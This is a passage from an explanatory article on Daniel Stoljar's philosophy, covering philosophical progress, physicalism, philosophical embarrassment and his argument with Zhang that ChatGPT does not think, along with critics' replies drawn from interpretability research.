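Stoljar replies that a topic can last for centuries while the questions about it change. Historians still study the fall of Rome, as they did three hundred years ago, but presumably they ask different questions now. Similarly, Descartes and Jackson both wrote about mind and matter, but Descartes was mostly interested in thought and the intellect, which Jackson's article about Mary doesn't discuss. Descartes also believed that matter is simply extension in space, and Jackson doesn't.

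In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, a 2017 chapter that sets out the case briefly, Stoljar goes further and argues that Descartes's problem has a solution. He presents it as a conflict between three claims:

1. Every truth is a truth about extension or depends on truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought are neither.
3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes's argument for dualism assumed that we have a clear idea of matter. That was plausible if matter is extension, since geometry tells us what extension is. But philosophers and scientists later came to think that matter is distinct from the space it fills. What fills space is an open question, so we no longer have the clear idea that Descartes needed. Even if he was right that thought doesn't depend on extension, it may still depend on matter.

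Stoljar's other example is David Hume's problem of induction. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that all observed emeralds are green. According to Stoljar, Hume assumed that such an inference is rational only if the premise logically guarantees the conclusion. Almost all philosophers now reject this assumption, because a premise can also support a conclusion by making it sufficiently probable. Without the assumption, Hume's argument does not show that induction is irrational.

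Stoljar grants that a new problem soon replaces each solved one, but denies that this counts against philosophical progress. Philosophers of mind, for example, no longer ask how thought could depend on extension, but they still argue about consciousness and the brain. If a historian discovers that the First World War caused the Second, we can go on to ask what caused the First, but the historian has still made a discovery. A standard that rules out progress whenever a further question arises would rule it out in every field.

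Stoljar acknowledges that this answers the objection only if the new problem is in fact new. But we can describe questions more or less generally. "Could thought depend on extension?" is Descartes's question and not Jackson's, but "Could a purely physical thing have a mind?" seems to belong to both. Stoljar shows that one important argument for dualism fails. That is progress, and philosophers achieved some of it by examining the argument. But a pessimist who wanted to know whether dualism is true can reasonably say that this question is still open.

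Stoljar also considers the complaint that philosophers make only negative progress, by finding out which theories are wrong. He replies that when several plausible claims conflict, the only way to solve the problem is to give one up. He adds that philosophers have also made progress with theories. For example, many now think that a conscious state consists in being aware of certain properties, and he regards this as better information about consciousness than we had before.

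*Philosophy's Future*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the collection in which the chapter appeared, sets out a different argument for pessimism, that scientists move towards consensus on the right answers while philosophers disagree perpetually. Stoljar's examples partly answer this argument, since hardly anyone still thinks that matter is extension or that good reasoning must be deductive. But this is agreement about what to reject, and two famous cases are not enough to show how often philosophers reach agreement or how they compare with scientists.

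### Physicalism and the idea of philosophy

Stoljar told Marshall that one of the main reasons physicalism interests him is its effect on how philosophers understand their own subject. Stoljar (2024), in *The Materialist Sixties*, traces this effect to the 1960s, when W. V. Quine, J. J. C. Smart, Armstrong, Lewis and others published major works on physicalism. If everything is physical, philosophers can ask what meaning, morality, consciousness or anything else that interests them must be in order to exist in a physical world. They call these "placement questions". Even people who doubted physicalism asked them. Saul Kripke, for example, argued against it by asking whether mental facts follow from a complete physical description of the world.

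Stoljar thinks this solved an old problem. Since philosophy became a modern academic discipline in the nineteenth century, philosophers have struggled to say what it is for. As Richard Rorty put it, if philosophers imitate scientists, the sciences will push them aside, and if they become historians of ideas, the humanities will absorb them. Placement questions gave philosophers a subject of their own, which they could investigate by broadly the same methods as everyone else.

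But Smart and others tied physicalism to the physics of their own day. Stoljar sees this as a leftover from the positivists, some of whom had wanted a single basic language that could state every meaningful claim. If contemporary physics already gives us all the basic facts, two philosophers who disagree about meaning can expect no more evidence. Richard Cartwright called such a disagreement an "ultimate impasse", and there seems little reason to continue it.

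Stoljar would keep the placement questions but drop the assumption that we already know the relevant facts. He suggests saying only that the world has some fundamental elements that generate everything else, without claiming that contemporary physics has identified them. This is compatible with the unknown facts in the epistemic view, but also with dualism, since a dualist can agree and add that experience is one of the elements. To exclude dualism, Stoljar would have to say what the elements are not, which is very close to the via negativa.

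The assumption that the facts are in appears again in *Philosophical Embarrassment* (Stoljar 2026). In an interview quoted by Daily Nous in *Philosophical Exceptionalism & Philosophical Writing*, Stoljar suggests that academic fields often have an emotion of their own and that philosophy's is embarrassment. Stoljar's paper draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who thought people feel embarrassed when someone in a situation they are part of seems to break a social rule they accept. You can therefore learn which rules people accept by looking at what embarrasses them.

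Some of the embarrassment is moral. Many philosophers are embarrassed by Immanuel Kant's racism, and Stoljar thinks this makes sense if they believe their job includes honouring a tradition in which Kant is a hero. If they aimed only to find the truth about philosophical questions, they could condemn his racism without being embarrassed.

Philosophers are embarrassed that they seem never to answer their questions. Stoljar thinks this embarrassment shows that they regard philosophy as an ordinary discipline, in which people use normal rational methods and can reasonably expect to succeed. They feel that they are not keeping up with biologists and historians. Stoljar denies that there is a history of failure to be embarrassed about. He is also unconvinced by philosophers who would respond that philosophy is a special case, for example because its problems are confusions rather than real questions.

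Stoljar blames philosophy's apparent failure on three assumptions: that philosophical problems never change, that all the relevant facts are in, and that a solution would have to be a pithy idea that suddenly settles everything. He is persuasive about the last two, which would make almost any field look bad. The first is less clearly a mistake, because it depends on how generally we describe the problems. A philosopher who has always wanted to know whether dualism is true may still find the lack of an answer a little embarrassing.

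## The argument with Zhihe Vincent Zhang that ChatGPT does not think

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, published in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT did think, it would be both rational and not rational. Nothing can be both, so they conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think.

Both authors work on introspection. Stoljar's rationalist theory resembles one that Sydney Shoemaker defended in the 1980s and 1990s. In a 2026 handbook chapter listed on PhilPeople, Stoljar contrasts the two and argues that his version keeps the spirit of Shoemaker's while avoiding its problems.

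Zhang studied philosophy at ANU and stayed there to write a doctoral thesis on introspection. According to MINT Lab's *Zhihe (Vincent) Zhang*, his main interest is the transparency account, the view that people learn about their own minds by following rules such as "if P, believe that you believe P". On this view, you find out whether you believe it is raining by thinking about the weather rather than looking inward. When Zhang joined the MINT Lab, an ANU research group on AI, he wanted to explore whether theories of introspection could help people interpret language models. His interests overlap with Stoljar's, but this doesn't explain how they came to write the paper.

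### The argument

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The argument about it is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

In *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager define the argument's terms before criticising it. A thinker makes an inference when it moves from some beliefs, the premises, to another belief, the conclusion. The inference is correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. For example, wet streets support the conclusion that it rained but don't guarantee it. A thinker is rational if it makes correct inferences in most cases.

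The argument is valid, so anyone who believes that ChatGPT thinks has to reject one of the premises.

### Evidence about words

Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that ChatGPT's evidence would be of the wrong kind. Any beliefs it had to reason from would be about statistical patterns in text, but its conclusions would be about the world.

Suppose you ask ChatGPT for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". If it thinks, it has presumably concluded that Canberra is the capital of Australia. But its evidence would be something like this: "Canberra" usually comes after the words "the capital of Australia is". Drawing that conclusion from that evidence confuses a word with the thing it stands for, like saying that the city of Canberra has eight letters. Philosophers call this a use–mention mistake. If all of ChatGPT's evidence is about words, it would make this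 mistake almost every time it drew a conclusion about anything else.

One possible reply is that ChatGPT's conclusions are about words too. It may conclude only that "Canberra" is the most likely next word, which its evidence supports very well. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, Stoljar and Zhang accept this possibility but don't think it helps much, since ChatGPT would then be making correct inferences only about tokens.

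This reply seems to concede too much. The definition of rationality doesn't restrict what the inferences are about, so if ChatGPT usually reasons correctly about tokens, it is rational and the second premise is false. Stoljar and Zhang could restrict their argument to thinking about the world, but that would leave open the possibility that ChatGPT thinks about words, even if this would be a strange sort of thinking.

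Word patterns may also not be such bad evidence. People usually write the truth about capital cities, so the fact that they often write "Canberra" is evidence that Canberra is the capital. A historian would rely on a similar pattern in the records of a lost civilisation, but would have to know what the words meant and have some reason to trust the writers. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that ChatGPT can't learn either of these things because it only ever gets more text.

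The transparency account, on which you infer "I believe that it is raining" from "it is raining", raises a different problem. The weather is at best weak evidence about your beliefs, so this inference looks incorrect by the paper's definition. But it is a good inference, because anyone who makes it ends up with a true belief. If so, an inference can be good even when its premise does little to support its conclusion, and showing that premises about words do little to support conclusions about cities isn't enough to show that ChatGPT would be irrational.

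### The contrast with Bender and Koller

Stoljar and Zhang end their paper by contrasting their argument with a better-known one from computational linguistics. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on form, such as text without the things the text is about, has no way to learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus that listens in on a telegraph cable between two islands. The octopus learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and can imitate one of the islanders quite well. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it. The octopus has never seen anything on the islands, so on their argument it can't understand what a catapult is or predict how one would work.

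This argument is about meaning, while Stoljar and Zhang's is about thought. A dog can't learn English by listening to the radio, but it may still think. So even if Bender and Koller are right, ChatGPT might think without understanding the words it produces. Stoljar and Zhang suppose for the sake of argument that ChatGPT has beliefs, and try to show that this leads to a contradiction.

Still, both arguments depend on the same weak assumption, that a system given only text is cut off from the things the text describes.

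### What a model can learn from text

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein give reasons to doubt this idea. They aren't sure what the octopus can represent, but they point out that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

Their main evidence comes from research on what happens inside language models. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong 1.7 per cent of the time.

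This alone would be weak evidence, since a powerful probe might reconstruct the board from traces of the move list. So the researchers also edited the model's internal activity to change the state of a square, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. This is good evidence that the model itself was using a representation of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein also describe models trained only on text whose internal states track where places are and when events happened. Other researchers found that a version of the chatbot Claude used the same internal features for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that only the last step was specific to a language. It would be odd to say that these features are about patterns in English words.

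A system can learn from one kind of thing and have beliefs about another. When you see a cat on a chair, you learn about it from a pattern of light on your retinas. You believe that there is a cat on the chair, but you probably have no beliefs about the pattern. Similarly, if the Othello model has any beliefs, they seem more likely to be about the board, such as "that square is black", than about lists of moves.

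Goldstein and Levinstein think that having beliefs also requires stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence that LLMs have these inconclusive, so they don't claim to have shown that LLMs have beliefs. But this doesn't help Stoljar and Zhang much, because their second premise is about what ChatGPT's evidence would be *if* it did think.

The findings have limits. The rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, so a model of the board is far from a model of the physical world. Later researchers suggested that the Othello model produces its moves with thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. LLMs have also failed to make some simple inferences. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, discuss a study in which GPT-4 correctly answered 79 per cent of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33 per cent of questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's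 son?"

Cappelen and Dever nevertheless think that ChatGPT has beliefs and can revise them rationally. They told it that a bag held 999 large red marbles and one small blue one, and that they had picked one at random. ChatGPT was 99.9 per cent confident that the marble was red. When they added that the marble was small, its confidence fell to zero. If ChatGPT thinks, its evidence here seems to be what they told it about the marbles, and its inference is correct. A person who read about the marbles in a letter would also have received only words, though a sceptic might hold this against ChatGPT.

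### Must a thinker be rational?

The first premise has a long history, since many philosophers have held that thinkers are rational by nature. Stoljar and Zhang mean that thinkers are rational by and large, which allows for the well-known experiments in which people reason badly. They don't treat the premise as true by definition or as a necessary truth.

Stoljar and Zhang ask us to consider a thinker who never responds correctly to its evidence. Such a thinker might see rain and conclude that it is Tuesday, or smell smoke and conclude that nine is an even number. It would be hard to say why we should credit it with beliefs. In a passage that Gottlieb and colleagues quote, they say it would be better to assume that such an individual isn't a thinker.

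This is plausible, but it doesn't support the premise they need. It suggests that a thinker must get *some* inferences right, whereas being rational in their sense means getting *most* of them right. Someone who reasoned correctly a third of the time would surely still be a thinker, though a poor one. Stoljar and Zhang could weaken the first premise to match, but they would then have to claim in the second that ChatGPT, if it thinks, gets almost nothing right.

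Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise for a different reason. They argue that an irrational system must be making incorrect inferences, and that an incorrect inference is still an inference. A maths teacher who marks a student's inference wrong doesn't conclude that the student made none. They also hold that making inferences is a form of thinking, so if LLMs are irrational, they must be thinking.

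They argue that several different theories of inference support this. On one of them, even a lioness can infer. Some lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. If a storm leaves the sand slightly too thin to trap the giraffe, a lioness who attacks anyway and gets kicked in the head has still made an inference, though a bad one.

They are right about bad inferences, but this doesn't refute the first premise. "If ChatGPT is irrational, it thinks" is compatible with "if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational". Both are true if ChatGPT makes no inferences at all, which is what Stoljar and Zhang believe. A bad chess move is still a chess move, but someone who puts the pieces down at random isn't playing chess. Stoljar and Zhang can likewise say that a system whose inferences would all be wrong isn't making inferences.

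Cappelen and Dever point out that eight-year-olds contradict themselves and make things up, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Stoljar and Zhang can accept this, because eight-year-olds also get a lot right.

### Thinking without reasoning

A better counterexample to the first premise may be a system that is neither rational nor irrational because it doesn't reason. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare the choice between calling a system irrational and saying it doesn't reason to one that social scientists face. When people in another culture behave strangely, social scientists have to decide whether to call the behaviour irrational or explain it in some other way.

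Gottlieb and colleagues think that if LLMs think at all, they probably only associate. In association, one idea triggers another without being a reason for it, as "Paris" might make you think of France. If this counts as thinking, a system could think without making inferences, and so without being rational.

Stoljar and Zhang identify an association by how it can be changed. Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and get sick. Afterwards the smell makes you feel ill, even if you learn that someone had poisoned the fish. You can weaken the link by meeting the smell many times without getting sick (extinction) or by pairing it with something pleasant (counterconditioning), but you can't argue yourself out of it.

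Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what an LLM does:

- *More training on text* works like extinction. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", showing it many sentences without that pairing will weaken the link.
- *Training on human ratings* works like counterconditioning. If people give low scores to "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing it.
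- *Changing the settings*, such as how randomly the model picks its next word, doesn't act on any particular link, so it tells us nothing about what kind of link it is.
- *Chatting* with a model looks like giving it reasons. But its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed during a conversation. If an LLM's beliefs are stored in its weights, nothing you tell it can become a belief, so it can't act on what you say as a reason.

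The last step is doubtful. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting beliefs but can still reason about what you told them a moment ago. Goldstein and Levinstein look for an LLM's representations in its temporary activity rather than its weights, and that activity changes during a conversation. The marbles example also seems to pass the test that the lutefisk example failed, since a single relevant fact changed ChatGPT's answer at once. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association.

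If they are right anyway, they disagree with Stoljar and Zhang about less than it first seems. Both sides would say that ChatGPT doesn't infer anything. They would differ over whether mere association should be called thinking, which is partly a question about what the word means.

### Do the mathematical proofs of 2026 matter?

In 2026 AI models proved several open mathematical conjectures, and computer programs checked some of the proofs. These results give some reason to doubt the second premise, but not the first, which is about what any thinker must be like.

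Each step in a proof follows from earlier ones. If a model thinks while it writes a proof, its premises and conclusions are about the same things, whether numbers or only symbols. So its inferences are correct and involve no confusion between words and the world.

Stoljar and Zhang could reply that proofs are a small part of what LLMs produce and that we don't see all the failed attempts. Perhaps most of a model's inferences would still be incorrect. But they could no longer say that it never responds correctly to its evidence, and they supported their first premise by considering a thinker who never does. A thinker that can prove hard theorems but is hopeless at everything else would be very strange, but it is much harder to rule out than one that never responds correctly to its evidence.

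The proofs don't show that the models think. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a system can have an ability that involves inference without making the inference itself. For example, your visual system works out shapes from ambiguous patterns of light, but *you* don't infer anything when you see a chair. Perhaps something similar happens when a model writes a proof. Stoljar and Zhang would need a different argument to show this, though, because a correct proof gives them no reason to say that the model would be irrational if it thought.

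### Thinking and feeling

Whether AI systems think is a separate question from whether they feel anything. A creature might feel pain without making inferences, so the argument from rationality would not show that ChatGPT has no feelings. Stoljar's epistemic view, on which we don't know some of the facts relevant to consciousness, should make people hesitant to say which systems are conscious.

Stoljar has reviewed Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience*, a book about risk and precaution in humans, other animals and AI. PhilPeople lists the review as forthcoming in the journal *Mind*. It lists no other recent publications by Stoljar on AI risk or AI policy.
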